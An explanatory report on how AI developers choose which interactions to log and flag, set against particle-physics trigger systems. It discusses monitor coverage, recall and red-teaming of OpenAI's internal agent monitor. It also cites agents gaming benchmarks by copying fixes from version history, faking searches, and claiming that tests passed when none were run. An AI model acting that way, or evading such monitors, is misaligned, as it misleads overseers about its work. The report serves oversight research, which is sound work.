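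The researchers ran this system on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic in December 2025 in "shadow" mode, scoring real traffic without blocking anything. It flagged 0.05% of queries. They compare this with 0.38% for the 2025 system, but the improvement is probably smaller than the gap between those figures. The older figure is an increase in refusals, about 19 in 5,000 conversations, whereas the newer one is a share of individual queries. A version of the older design that they built for comparison flagged 0.073%.

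At these rates, a service with a billion interactions a day would send 55 million to the large classifier and flag 500,000. Paying people to read all the flagged interactions would cost about $210,000 a day. Anthropic designed the system to block responses, but a developer could use the same scores to decide what to keep. Storing all 55 million interactions that the probe selected would be cheap. But if a tenth contained identifying information, as in Anthropic's check of Claude conversations, the developer would be storing 5.5 million more such records each day, nearly all from people who had done nothing wrong.

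Google DeepMind's cascade applies two thresholds to a probe's score. It treats prompts below the lower threshold as harmless and prompts above the upper one as attacks, and sends only those in between to a language model. Kramár and colleagues highlight a setting that sends about 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. They report that a cascade can have a lower weighted error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, though the error bars are wide and overlap. Sending more prompts to Flash eventually made the results worse, because the probe was more reliable than Flash on prompts with very low or very high scores.

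The rarer the behavior, the fewer cases the judge has to review. Microsoft's first-stage classifier sent the judge 27% of cases on a test set that contained many examples of the eight behaviors, but only 2.9% on WildChat, a public collection of real conversations. The full cascade's precision on the test set was 86%, compared with 80% for the judge alone, but both figures would fall in ordinary traffic, where a larger share of responses are harmless.

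By October 2026, OpenAI was using several layers to monitor its internal use of models. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists activation probes, a model that reviews the activity, an investigative agent, an automated investigation and finally a human response. Particle colliders use multi-level triggers for much the same reason, since they too can closely examine only a small share of events.

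### Deciding at the start or after the end

Engineers who run large websites also have to choose when to decide which records to keep. A page request may pass through dozens of servers, and engineers record its path, called a trace, to find faults. With *head-based sampling*, the system decides when the request arrives whether to keep its trace. With *tail-based sampling*, the system temporarily holds all the pieces of the trace and decides after the request has finished.

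Hashing a conversation identifier is a form of head-based sampling, and it needs no temporary store. Because the decision can't depend on anything that happens later, this method works for a baseline sample but can't pick out conversations that go wrong. A classifier that reads only the user's opening request can do somewhat better, but it will miss an agent that starts with a harmless task and misbehaves two hours later.

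Tail-based sampling lets the trigger base its decision on the whole interaction, including the result of every tool call and the user's reaction, but the system has to hold everything until the interaction ends. For the illustrative service, a 30-minute buffer would take only about 210 gigabytes, but some agents run for days or weeks. If the buffer fails or fills up, the longest runs are the most likely to be lost. Conversations also have no definite end, since a user can return a month later. The developer might treat a day of silence as the end and make a new decision if the user comes back, but by then the system may have deleted the earlier part.

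A trigger that runs only after the response is complete can't stop a harmful answer. Anthropic's exchange classifier scores the response as the model writes it, so it can stop one partway through. A logging trigger that fires midway still needs a buffer of the earlier text, or the record will begin at the alarm and leave out what led to it.

The developer also has to decide how much of the buffer to save. A flagged response is often impossible to judge without the request, so the minimum to save is usually the whole exchange. With agents, an instruction or a faulty tool result may cause the flagged behavior hundreds of steps later. Complete runs are cheap to store, but a longer record exposes more of the user's work.

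### Severity tiers and behavior that takes many steps

A classifier's score normally measures how likely an interaction is to be bad, not how bad it would be. A 2% chance that an agent is trying to disable its own monitoring deserves attention before a 90% chance that it ignored a formatting instruction. Developers therefore sort flagged interactions into severity tiers. The system might send possible top-tier cases to an on-call team within minutes and keep their full records, while counting the lowest-tier cases and saving only a random sample. A classifier also assigns the tiers, so reviewers may never see a serious case that it rates as minor.

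Some serious behavior consists of individually minor steps. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that could work on its own for very long periods. The company's controls mostly checked one action at a time, blocking forbidden actions and requiring user approval for sensitive ones. They could miss a sequence of acceptable-looking steps that led to something the user would never have approved. After several incidents, OpenAI paused access to the model and added a monitor that reads the whole run so far and can pause it to ask the user whether to continue.

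OpenAI then replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misconduct, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low severity. This evidence is encouraging but limited, because OpenAI had built the safeguards in response to these incidents, and the model did not always misbehave in the same way in the replays.

Psychological harm can also build up gradually. Hundreds of affectionate replies from a chatbot may encourage a lonely user to withdraw from other people, even though a single one is usually harmless. Akpinar and colleagues flag individual responses and suggest tracking how the flags accumulate. In a set of conversations about delusions, the behaviors they measured persisted from one response to the next far more often than they would if each response were independent. A trigger could therefore respond to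 a run of weak flags and ignore isolated ones.

The same approach could work across separate conversations. Suppose a type of request is three times as common among people planning an attack as among other users. One such request is weak evidence, but if the requests were independent, thirteen from the same account would multiply the odds by 3¹³, or about 1.6 million. That would raise a one-in-a-million chance that the user is planning an attack to better than even. However, a security researcher might send thirteen such requests in a morning, all for the same legitimate reason. Treating them as independent would overstate the evidence and cause a false alarm, just as it does with two similar classifiers.

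To add up evidence this way, the system has to link an account's requests over time. It could keep a running score without storing the text, but then a reviewer checking an alarm would have nothing to read. Using several accounts would also let an attacker split up the evidence, unless the developer can connect the accounts. How much of this data a developer may keep depends mainly on privacy.

### OpenAI's monitor for internal coding agents

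In March 2026, OpenAI published figures from a monitor that checks coding agents used by its own staff. *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) describes the system, which is tail-based and reviews each run within 30 minutes of its end. A version of GPT-5.4 Thinking reads the full conversation, the agent's written reasoning and its tool calls, then assigns a category and a severity level. People see only the cases it flags as suspicious.

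Over five months, the monitor reviewed tens of millions of runs. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts, few enough for people to read every one. If the total was 20 million runs, that is one in 20,000. Many of these alerts came from staff testing the system. No real conversation triggered the highest level, which covers behavior such as coherent scheming.

OpenAI said that less than 0.1% of the traffic was outside the monitor's coverage, mostly in custom or local set-ups. With 20 million runs, that could be up to 20,000, and they are not a random sample. An unusual set-up may give an agent unusual access, so the rate of misbehavior there could be quite different.

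*Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes a three-week examination of OpenAI's monitoring system, as it stood on and before July 21, by researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organizations. METR estimated that the system covered roughly 75% to 94% of internal agent traffic, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR and Redwood Research Report Gaps in OpenAI's Internal AI Agent Monitoring* (2026). This does not necessarily contradict OpenAI's March figure of 99.9%, which was for coding agents and came four months earlier, but that figure is a poor guide to how much of the company's agent activity the monitor covered by the summer. OpenAI was already expanding the system at the time.

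How much can be concluded from the absence of top-level alerts depends even more on the monitor's recall. Since the monitor read nearly all the covered runs, the main uncertainty is how much scheming it failed to detect in them. By the rule of three, zero alerts is compatible with an expected number of alerts of up to about three. The upper limit on actual cases over the five months is therefore about six if the monitor detects half of all scheming, and about 300 if it detects one case in a hundred.

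OpenAI's main evidence about recall was that the monitor had flagged every interaction that employees reported independently, as well as others that nobody had reported. This shows that the monitor wasn't missing the obvious cases, but it is a weak measure of overall recall, because employees report only the misbehavior they notice, which is probably also the easiest for a monitor to detect.

Suppose there are 1,000 incidents, 200 blatant and 800 subtle. The monitor catches all the blatant ones and 10% of the subtle ones, or 280 in total. Employees report 50 incidents, all blatant. The monitor has caught 100% of the reported incidents but only 28% of all incidents. More reports of blatant incidents would not reveal that the monitor misses most of the subtle ones.

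The number of reports also matters. If employees had reported only five incidents, a monitor with 55% recall for that kind of incident would still catch all five about one time in twenty. With 20 reports, a monitor would need 86% recall to have the same chance of catching them all.

OpenAI acknowledged that it could not yet confidently measure how much the monitor missed in open-ended real use. In a separate test, agents tried to sabotage code and the monitor caught every attempt, but the company noted that the test was easier than real use in several respects. By October, it listed several ways to check the monitor: tests on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, audits of current traffic, and attempts by testers to defeat it. Testers can count the misses in simulated attacks because they know how many attacks they made, but this measures recall only for the kinds of misconduct that someone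 thought to simulate.

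## How can a log catch behaviors that nobody expected?

Triggers are built to find behaviors that developers anticipated. Classifiers for weapons, fraud and self-harm, for example, aren't designed to flag calculator hacking, the sham searches that OpenAI discovered only after releasing GPT-5.1. To find behavior that no trigger covers, a developer can group similar interactions and look for surprising groups, run new detectors over old records, or collect reports from people who noticed something wrong.

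### How Clio groups conversations

Clio, a system Anthropic described in December 2024, starts with a sample of conversations, a million or more in its larger runs. A small model, Claude 3 Haiku, reads each conversation and answers a fixed question about it, such as what the user asked for. It is instructed to use at most two sentences and leave out names and other identifying details. Another model converts each answer into an *embedding*, a list of 768 numbers, so that answers with similar meanings have similar lists. An algorithm called k-means then groups the embeddings into a chosen number of clusters, often thousands.

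Clio drops any cluster with too few conversations or too few separate accounts. To name each remaining cluster, Claude 3.5 Sonnet reads 50 random summaries from it and 50 similar ones from outside it, then writes a title and a two-sentence description. A model then removes any cluster whose description contains private information. Analysts browse the remaining clusters in a hierarchy, from a few dozen broad topics down to specific ones. In the check of 5,000 conversations, identifying information appeared in about 10% of the raw text, 1.5% of the summaries and none of the cluster descriptions.

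Grouping conversations can reveal abuse that is not visible in any single one. Clio found a large cluster in which many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. None of the conversations broke Anthropic's rules, so a classifier checking them one at a time would have had nothing to flag. Staff investigated, concluded that the accounts were coordinated, and removed them.

Tamkin and colleagues checked each stage by hand. They judged 96% of 200 summaries accurate, and most errors came from long conversations where the summary left out some topics. On average, about 3% of the conversations in a cluster did not clearly belong there. They also generated 19,476 artificial conversations on 20 known topics, and Clio sorted 94% of them correctly. On a similar set covering 18 harmful topics, it sorted 84% correctly, and they attribute the lower score partly to Claude's evasiveness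 about such material. These results are good for common topics, but each topic had roughly a thousand conversations, so the test doesn't show whether Clio would reveal something that happened once.

### What Clio showed about the safety classifiers

Tamkin and colleagues also used Clio to look for mistakes in Anthropic's safety classifiers. Claude rated 500,000 conversations from 1 to 5 by how concerning they were. The researchers then compared each cluster's average rating with the share of its conversations that the classifiers had flagged. The correlation was 0.71, and the clusters where the two measures disagreed pointed to both false positives and false negatives.

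The classifiers wrongly flagged requests for résumé advice, possibly because résumés contain many personal details and the classifiers check for attempts to track people. They also wrongly flagged questions about the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons monsters and harmless programming questions about security. They often missed translations of sexually explicit text. They flagged 60% of a cluster about writing novels with extreme sexual and violent content, and 31% of a cluster about unconstrained role-play on sensitive themes.

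The comparison assumes that Claude's rating is correct. That rating agreed fairly well with human judgments on the 200 hand-checked conversations, with a rank correlation of 0.84. However, if Claude and the classifiers overlooked the same kind of harm, the cluster would look harmless on both measures. The comparison also doesn't show that the classifiers should have flagged the other 69% of the role-play conversations, because a high average is weak evidence about any single conversation.

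### What has followed Clio

Anthropic has since renamed the system Anthropic Insights and opened it to some outside researchers. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes studies by groups at Stanford, Oxford and METR, each covering about 250,000 conversations. The researchers chose the questions and saw only clusters and totals. Because nobody could read the conversations, badly worded questions were hard to spot.

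Questions about misconduct are especially risky, according to Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026). When asked what Claude did wrong, Claude will find a fault in almost every conversation, and a cluster of users whom it merely agreed with may be labeled "uncritical sycophancy". Anthropic advises against using the clusters to measure how common a harm is, and notes that the accuracy figures from 2024 covered topics, not judgments about the model's behavior.

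*Hodoscope* (Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan, 2026) presents a tool that compares groups of agent runs, such as different models attempting the same tasks. It summarizes each action, places similar summaries close together on a map, and highlights areas where one group has many more actions than the others. On Commit0, a benchmark in which agents rewrite code that the organizers have deleted from a project, the tool showed that MiniMax-M2.5 consulted the project's version history unusually often. The model was copying the deleted code from there. After the benchmark's maintainers closed the loophole, its score fell from 50% to 18.8%.

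Across three test sets, a reviewer following Hodoscope's suggested order would reach the first misbehaving action by about the fourth action reviewed, versus between the sixth and the ninety-first in random order. But the tool needs a comparison group, and a fault that all the groups share wouldn't stand out. The behaviors it found were also fairly common. In two of the test sets, they made up about 1% and 2% of the actions, at least 10,000 times the rate of a one-in-a-million behavior. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that misbehavior in a single run may not form a visible cluster.

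A developer can also estimate how much a search has left undiscovered. The Good–Turing method divides the number of kinds of failure seen exactly once by the total number of failures. If 1,000 failures include 12 such kinds, the chance that the next failure will be of a new kind is about 1.2%. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) develops upper bounds on the probability of unseen failures. One version needs no list of failure types because it judges whether a failed session is new by comparing it with earlier ones. The bounds held in trials that drew on 4,961 recorded sessions. But someone still has to recognize each session as a failure, and these methods don't measure how serious a new kind of failure would be.

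### Do minimum cluster sizes hide the rarest events?

Minimum cluster sizes protect privacy because a cluster with only one or two accounts could expose what a particular person discussed. Anthropic plans to raise its minimums substantially after outside testers linked one cluster to a specific open-source project, though not to any user. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) found that minimum sizes and Clio's other layers of protection still do not guarantee privacy. *Urania* (2025) describes a system that formally guarantees privacy by releasing only keywords that several conversations share.

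All of these protections make rare behaviors harder to detect. Suppose the minimum cluster size is 50 conversations and the analyst samples a million. A one-in-a-million behavior would appear once on average, and a behavior that occurs in 0.003% of conversations would appear about 30 times. Neither would normally reach the minimum, even if all its cases fell into one cluster.

Anthropic already removes the minimum when it uses Clio for safety investigations, where staff can trace results to individual accounts, but this doesn't solve the problem. K-means puts every conversation into some cluster, so a lone case usually ends up among many loosely similar ones. The naming model reads 50 summaries from a cluster, so in a cluster of 1,000 there is only a 5% chance that it reads the lone case. Its instructions also tell it to choose a name that reflects most of the summaries, not just one or two.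 Tamkin and colleagues say that Clio is not useful for finding a single example of extreme misuse.

A larger sample would include more cases of a rare behavior, but they would still be hard to find. Fifty million conversations would contain about 50 cases of a one-in-a-million behavior, and running Clio on them would cost about $24,000 at 2024 prices. At an average of 100 conversations per cluster, the figure used in Clio's cost estimate, the analyst would have 500,000 clusters to look through. Using fewer, larger clusters would hide the 50 cases among unrelated conversations.

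Narrowing the sample is more effective. When Anthropic released a model in October 2024 that could operate a computer, it ran Clio on conversations in which Claude had done so. If such conversations are 1% of traffic, a fault that occurs only in them is a hundred times as common in the narrowed sample as in traffic overall.

What the summaries cover matters as much as the sample. Calculator hacking, in which the model faked a search, appeared in about 350 of every million GPT-5.4 responses, so a sample of a million would contain enough cases to pass a minimum of 50. But an analyst would miss the behavior if the summaries covered only what users asked for. The analyst would have to ask about the model's conduct, and Anthropic warns that the answers to such questions can mislead.

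### Searching old records with a new detector

A behavior is much easier to recognize once someone has described it. On SWE-bench, another coding benchmark, some agents looked up the correct fix in the project's version history. When Zhong and colleagues showed one of these lookups to Claude Opus 4.6, it labeled the action "a routine investigation step". It identified the problem when they also gave it a report describing the loophole. A strong model could therefore miss a behavior even if it read every record on the day it was made, then find it in the same records months later, once someone had described it.

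The retention window determines how far back that later search can go. Suppose a model released on March 2, 2026 sometimes invents test results. An engineer notices 100 days later, on June 10, and a detector is ready on June 24.

| Retention window | Oldest record if deletion stops on June 10 | Oldest record if deletion continues until June 24 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 days | June 3 | June 17 |
| 30 days | May 11 | May 25 |
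| 90 days | March 12 | March 26 |
| 180 days | Before the release | Before the release |

With a 30-day window, the developer can search at most 30 of the 100 days. If the behavior was already common on May 11, the developer can't tell from the records whether it came with the model or with a later change, such as a new system prompt. With a 7-day window and no pause in deletion, every record from before the discovery is gone by the time the detector is ready.

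A baseline sample kept for longer could fill part of the gap. Keeping one in 10,000 interactions from the illustrative service would leave 10 million records from those 100 days. They would include about ten cases of a one-in-a-million behavior, enough to show that it existed before May but not to track its rate from week to week.

Another option is to delete the text and keep only the classifier scores, which take little space and reveal less about users. But each score measures only what its classifier was built to detect. Two coding sessions might both score 0.01 for cyberattacks and 0.02 for self-harm even though the agent invented test results in only one of them, and nobody could tell from the scores which one it was.

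Embeddings preserve more information. *Taxi* (Dar, 2026) describes a system that stores an embedding for every step of an agent's run and can sort old steps into new clusters without rereading them. But an embedding may lose details needed to answer a new question, and a reviewer can't read one to check an alarm. The system also keeps the full text of every step.

If the log keeps the full text, searching it for a particular command or error message costs almost nothing, but the search misses cases with different wording. A language model can apply a written definition to every record, but it has to reread them all whenever the definition changes. At a tenth of a cent per interaction, rereading 30 days of the illustrative service's traffic would cost $30 million. If a cheap classifier first narrowed the traffic to 2.9%, as Microsoft's did on WildChat, the cost of running the language model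 would fall to about $870,000.

Running new detectors over old conversations can find past cases, but it doesn't measure how many there were. Akpinar and colleagues ran their new detectors over several existing collections of conversations and checked some of the flagged responses by hand. Because they didn't check any unflagged responses, they could estimate precision but not recall or prevalence.

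Adding a newly discovered behavior to an existing monitor can also make it worse. Zhong and colleagues added six examples of cheating to the instructions of several monitors. Two older models improved, but the share of cheating runs that GPT-5.4-mini caught fell from 86% to 58%, at a false-positive rate of 5%. The researchers suggest that the examples may have narrowed what GPT-5.4-mini looked for. A developer could avoid this by running a separate detector for the new behavior alongside the unchanged monitor.

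### Reports from users, staff and outside researchers

People can report a single event, whereas clustering needs dozens. A user whose agent deleted the wrong files can say so the same day. People also know things that the log doesn't contain, such as what they meant by a request or whether the booking the model claimed to have made really exists. Employees who use a model for their own work are well placed to notice when it exceeds its instructions. If the provider doesn't store a customer's records, a report may be the only evidence of what happened.

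Outside researchers look in places the developer's classifiers may not cover. Jacob Kahn described the SWE-bench loophole in a public post in September 2025, and Zhong and colleagues reported the one in Commit0 to its maintainers. Both loopholes were in public benchmarks, where outsiders could inspect the tasks and the agents' actions. Outsiders are far less likely to find a fault that appears only in private conversations.

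Complaints, like OpenAI's search for souring moods, are more likely to reveal faults that annoy users than faults that don't. Many complaints may also be about justified refusals, since Anthropic says that in early results from the Oxford study, people tended to push back when Claude refused or disagreed.

The number of reports depends on how many events occur, what share of them people notice, and what share of those they report. Suppose a fault occurs 1,000 times a day, users notice 10% of cases, and they report 1% of the ones they notice. The developer receives one report a day. After a news story about the fault, users notice 40% of cases and report 5% of those. Reports rise to 20 a day, although the fault is no more common. Even if the developer had halved the number of events, reports would have risen tenfold. Some of the reports may also describe the same widely shared screenshot.

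Reports are therefore much better for discovering a fault than for tracking it. Each report should include a copy of the conversation, because a service that keeps logs for 30 days may have deleted the original by the time a user complains on day 40. With a few confirmed examples, the developer can build a detector and run it on baseline samples from before and after the news story to see whether the fault itself has become more common.

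## How do particle physicists choose which collisions to record?

Physicists at the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) also search for rare and sometimes unexpected events in a stream of data too large to keep. The LHC sends bunches of protons in opposite directions around a ring, and the bunches cross inside large detectors up to 40 million times a second. Physicists call each crossing an event. According to Gligorov and Doglioni's *Summary of the trigger systems of the Large Hadron Collider experiments* (2024), a typical detector would have to write up to 40 terabytes a second to record every event in full. About one gigabyte a second reaches permanent storage. The illustrative AI service with a billion interactions a day produces 10 terabytes of text a day, and a detector recording every event could produce that much data in a quarter of a second.

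### Two stages of selection

CMS and ATLAS are the LHC's two general-purpose detectors. *Enriching the physics program of the CMS experiment via data scouting* (2024) describes the CMS selection system. The LHC has 40 million slots for crossings each second but leaves some empty, so about 30 million crossings occur each second.

The first stage, the Level-1 trigger, consists of custom electronics. The detector holds each event's data for about four microseconds while the electronics examine a coarse version of it. They use data only from the calorimeters, which measure energy, and from the detectors for muons, which are particles similar to electrons but heavier. New crossings can arrive every 25 nanoseconds, so up to 160 events can be awaiting a decision at once. The trigger passes about 100,000 events a second, the most that the detector can read out, and the rest are permanently lost.

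The second stage, the high-level trigger, is software running on a large group of ordinary processors. In 2018 it could spend about 600 milliseconds on each event, so it was working on some 60,000 events at once. *Performance of heavy-flavour jet identification in the CMS high-level trigger* (2026) describes hundreds of selection algorithms at this stage. Like a cascade of AI classifiers, each algorithm runs its fast steps first and its slow ones only on the events that remain. In a typical period of running in 2024, the software kept about 7,000 events a second, or one crossing in 4,300.

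Website engineers would call this tail-based sampling with a very short buffer. An AI developer can store text for days or weeks before deciding what to keep, so it doesn't need to copy the four-microsecond deadline. Physicists' methods for tracking what they discard are more relevant.

### Prescales and zero-bias data

CMS often uses a *prescaled* trigger for kinds of event that are useful but far too common to keep in full. The trigger keeps only a fraction of the events that meet its conditions, such as one in 1,000. According to *Strategy and performance of the CMS long-lived particle trigger program* (2026), physicists use these triggers for calibration and to measure efficiency, and typically give them looser conditions than the main triggers. Because physicists know the fraction, they can count each event saved at one in 1,000 as 1,000 events, a simple case of inverse-probability weighting.

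An AI developer could do the same with a rule that flags every run in which an agent deletes a file. If the rule flags two million runs a day, keeping one in 1,000 leaves about 2,000 records, enough to estimate the total to within about 2%. But if 50 of each day's two million flagged runs destroyed something important, the developer would save only one of those every 20 days on average. So the developer should add a stricter rule that keeps every run in which the agent deletes, say, a database or a backup.

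The fraction is useful only if analysts know which one applied when the system saved the record. ATLAS divides its running time into blocks of about a minute, during which the trigger settings and the state of the detector stay the same, according to *The ATLAS Trigger System for LHC Run 3 and Trigger performance* (2024). At CMS, the collision rate falls over the hours that a set of protons circulates, so in 2018 CMS gradually lowered some thresholds to use the freed capacity. An AI developer could similarly relax its triggers at night, when reviewers or processors have spare capacity. Each record would then need to include the version of the rules in force, or an analyst might mistake the nightly change for a rise in misbehavior.

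Physicists also keep some events regardless of what they contain. *Evaluation of Novel Fast Machine Learning Algorithms for Knowledge-Distillation-Based Anomaly Detection* (2025) describes CMS's *zero-bias* data as the output of a random trigger that doesn't favor any kind of physics. This baseline sample shows physicists what ordinary events look like, and they can use it to estimate how often a trigger would fire. If a new AI classifier flags 50 interactions in a baseline sample of 100,000, the developer can expect about 500,000 flags a day on the illustrative service, and can raise the threshold before the flags reach reviewers.

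Zero-bias data contain very few rare events, for the same reason that a baseline sample of conversations contains very few rare behaviors. For some purposes ATLAS instead uses an "enhanced bias" sample, which includes more of the rarer events, and weights each event to correct for this.

ATLAS has another safeguard that an AI developer could easily copy. When its selection system fails on an event, ATLAS saves the event in a separate "debug stream" and recovers it later (Toffolin 2025, *The ATLAS Trigger System*). An AI classifier might similarly time out on an agent run with thousands of steps. If the logging system scores a timed-out run as harmless, the longest and strangest runs will be missing from the log.

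### Scouting and parking

CMS saves most of its full records in a standard stream and processes them after about two days. To save more events than this stream can handle, it also uses *scouting*, which saves many events in a much smaller format, and *parking*, which saves full data but leaves it unprocessed until computers are free. The table gives typical average rates.

| Stream | What CMS saves | Events per second, 2018 | Events per second, 2023 |
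|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Full data, processed promptly | 1,000 | 1,700 |
| Parking | Full data, processed later | 3,000 | 2,660 |
| Scouting | A summary of each event | 5,000 | 17,000 |

In scouting, the high-level trigger identifies the particles an event produced, saves a list of them with their energies and directions, and discards the raw data. Early in Run 3, which began in 2022, CMS saved about 26,000 events a second this way when collisions were most intense. Each record takes less than 10 kilobytes, compared with about a megabyte for a full event, so one second's records need no more space than 260 full events.

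The smaller format lets CMS lower its thresholds. The standard trigger for pairs of muons requires momenta of at least 17 and 8 GeV (a unit that particle physicists use for energy and momentum), while the scouting trigger requires only 3 GeV for each muon. CMS used scouting data from 2017 and 2018 to make the first observation of a particle called the eta meson decaying into four muons. About one eta meson in 200 million decays this way. It found roughly 50 such decays, along with 17 background events that looked similar.

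An AI developer could save a short summary of every interaction, with its classifier scores and a list of tool calls, and delete the text. Privacy is a better reason to do this than saving space. A summary can leave out most of what identifies a user, and a whole exchange on the illustrative service is already about as small as a scouting record.

However, scouting works only if the summary contains enough information to answer questions that nobody has asked yet. In physics this is realistic because an unknown particle often decays into familiar ones, so a physicist can discover it from a list of muons by finding more pairs than expected with the same combined mass. Conversations have no such fixed set of parts, and once the text is deleted, no later analysis can recover what the summary left out.

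CMS also checks the quality of its summaries by keeping both the full data and the scouting record for about 1% of events, chosen at random, and comparing the two. A developer that relied on summaries could do the same with the full text of a random 1% of interactions. This would reveal common kinds of omission, but probably not ones that affect only a few interactions in a million.

Parking suits an AI developer better because storing text costs less than reading it. In 2018 CMS used parking to collect about 10 billion events containing pairs of particles called b hadrons, then processed them in 2019 while the LHC was shut down. A developer could similarly store conversations during the day and have a strong model read them when its processors are idle. CMS could wait a year, but a developer that keeps conversations for only 30 days has to finish reading them in that time. Parking also delays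 any response. Finding a rare decay a year late does no harm, but an attacker could continue an attack during the delay.

### Measuring what a trigger misses

Physicists call a trigger's recall its *efficiency*. To measure it, they need events that the system kept for some other reason, because the events that the trigger itself selected include none that it missed.

ATLAS uses two main methods. In the *bootstrap* method, physicists test a strict trigger on events that a looser one selected, then test the looser one on events from an even looser or unbiased trigger. An AI developer could do this with a strict classifier, a loose one and a baseline sample. If the loose classifier catches 80% of the true cases in the baseline sample, and the strict one catches 90% of the true cases that the loose one flagged, then the strict one catches at least 72% overall. The 80% figure is hard to measure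 for a very rare behavior, because the baseline sample may contain no examples of it.

The other method is *tag-and-probe*, which uses particles that come in pairs, such as the two muons that a Z boson sometimes decays into. If the trigger detects one muon (the tag), the system saves the whole event. Physicists can find the second muon (the probe) in the full data and check whether the trigger detected it too. If the combined mass of the two muons is close to that of a Z boson, they probably came from one, so physicists can be fairly sure the second muon is real even if the trigger missed it.

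Consider 10,000 such decays and a trigger that detects each muon with a probability of 50%, independently of the other.

| Muons detected | Number of decays | Saved? |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 2,500 | Yes |
| One | 5,000 | Yes |
| Neither | 2,500 | No |

The 7,500 saved events contain 15,000 muons, of which the trigger detected 10,000. This implies an efficiency of 67%, which is too high because events with no detected muons were not saved. In tag-and-probe, physicists instead take each of the 10,000 detected muons as a tag and check whether the trigger also detected its partner. It did in 5,000 cases, which gives the correct efficiency of 50%. The physicists can then work out that the trigger saves 75% of these decays and must have missed 2,500.

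To use this method, an AI developer needs two independent signs of the same misbehavior. Suppose an agent sometimes reports that its tests passed when it never ran any. A simple rule can find these runs by comparing the agent's final message with the list of commands it ran. If the rule finds 200 such runs and a monitor that reads only the agent's messages flagged 140 of them, the monitor's recall for this kind of lie is about 70%. The developer has to apply the rule to all runs or to a random sample of them. If the system saved only the runs the monitor flagged, the 60 missed runs would be lost and the monitor's measured recall would be 100%.

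The method fails if the first sign appears mainly in cases that are easy to detect. Using employee reports to check OpenAI's monitor had this weakness. Physicists have a similar problem if both muons pass through a faulty part of the detector, but they know where each muon went and can check for this. A developer usually has no comparable way to confirm that the tagged cases are typical.

### Triggers for events that nobody predicted

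The Level-1 trigger at CMS has 141 purpose-built algorithms, and an event passes if any of them accepts it. They may all reject a kind of event that nobody anticipated. In 2024 CMS therefore began using two *anomaly triggers*, AXOL1TL and CICADA, which select events that differ from ordinary ones.

Both are based on an autoencoder, a neural network trained to compress its input into a few numbers and reconstruct the original from them. *Real-time Anomaly Detection at the L1 Trigger of CMS Experiment* (Gandrakota, 2024) describes how CMS trained them on zero-bias data from 2023. Since almost all of those events are ordinary, each network learns to reconstruct ordinary events well and makes larger errors on unusual ones, so the size of the error can serve as an anomaly score.

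AXOL1TL reads the momentum and direction of up to 10 jets (sprays of particles), four muons and four electrons or photons, along with a measure of missing momentum. To save time, the 2024 version ran only the compression half of the network and scored an event by how far the eight compressed numbers were from their usual values. The version introduced in 2025 uses the reconstruction error instead, and in simulations it catches a larger share of most hypothetical signals at the same total rate (Giacalone, 2026, *Machine learning for trigger, reconstruction and generation*).

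CICADA works on less processed data, an 18-by-14 grid of energy measurements that resembles a small image. Its full autoencoder is too large for the trigger electronics, so CMS trained a smaller network to predict the larger one's error. CICADA is better at finding events with many low-energy particles, while AXOL1TL is better at finding unusual combinations of recognizable particles.

CMS tested AXOL1TL on a copy of the trigger hardware that received live data but had no effect on what the detector recorded, much like Anthropic's shadow mode. CMS then ran the trigger at five thresholds. Events above the middle threshold went into scouting records, and only those above the highest went on to full processing. A developer who doesn't yet trust an anomaly detector could likewise save a summary of moderately odd interactions and the full text of the oddest.

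In 2024 the two triggers selected more than four billion events, according to *Unsupervised anomaly detection for real-time data acquisition in the CMS experiment* (2026). Almost 740 million of these, or about 18%, were events that no other Level-1 trigger would have kept. They took up less than 1% of the Level-1 trigger's output. Among events with two muons, AXOL1TL favored those containing Z bosons over those containing the J/psi, a lighter and more common particle. This shows that its score responds to something physical, but physicists already knew about both particles.

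The triggers have not yet led to a discovery. *Machine Learning on Heterogeneous, Edge, and Quantum Hardware for Particle Physics* (Gonski, Ott and colleagues, 2026) reports that the first analyses of AXOL1TL's 2024 data are still in development. ATLAS is introducing its own anomaly trigger, GELATO, more cautiously. Giacalone gives its rate at the first stage as one event a second, compared with a target of 500.

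CMS has already used anomaly detection to search ordinary recorded data from 2016 to 2018. Vami (2026), in *Model-independent searches and anomaly detection at the CMS experiment*, reports that none of the search's five methods found a significant excess of unusual events. In an earlier check, one type of method had found the top quark, an already known particle, without being told what to look for. For the simulated signals the physicists tested, all five methods were more sensitive than a general search but less sensitive than a search designed for that signal. If the same holds for AI logs, an anomaly detector would be a useful addition to classifiers for known misbehavior but a poor replacement for them.

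### When unusual only means large

CMS acknowledges that both of its anomaly triggers are more likely to select events with many particles and high total energy, most of which the existing triggers already collect. Clarke Hall and Konstantinidis (2025) explain in *DECADE* that this happens because energetic events are much rarer than ordinary ones, so a network trained on typical data treats them as anomalous. Strange events with low energy get lower anomaly scores and are more likely to be lost, although these are the events the existing triggers miss.

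An AI developer would probably have the same problem. A detector trained on typical conversations might give high scores to very long agent runs or to uncommon languages, even when nothing was wrong. Reviewers would then spend their time on harmless interactions that are easy to find by other means.

DECADE makes the threshold depend on the quantities that existing triggers use. For each combination of those quantities, a small model learns the score that only a fixed fraction of background events exceed. The trigger then keeps an event if its score is above the threshold for its combination. In an AI log, this could mean saving the oddest 0.1% of short chats and the oddest 0.1% of long agent runs, instead of the oddest 0.1% overall.

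Clarke Hall and Konstantinidis tested this on simulated events with a simplified set of two ordinary triggers. They required the anomaly trigger to select 1,350 events a second that neither ordinary trigger would keep. To do so, it had to select 1,620 events a second without the correction, of which 83% were unique, and 1,420 with it, of which 95% were unique. The corrected trigger also selected many more low-energy pairs of photons, but slightly fewer high-energy events with several jets.

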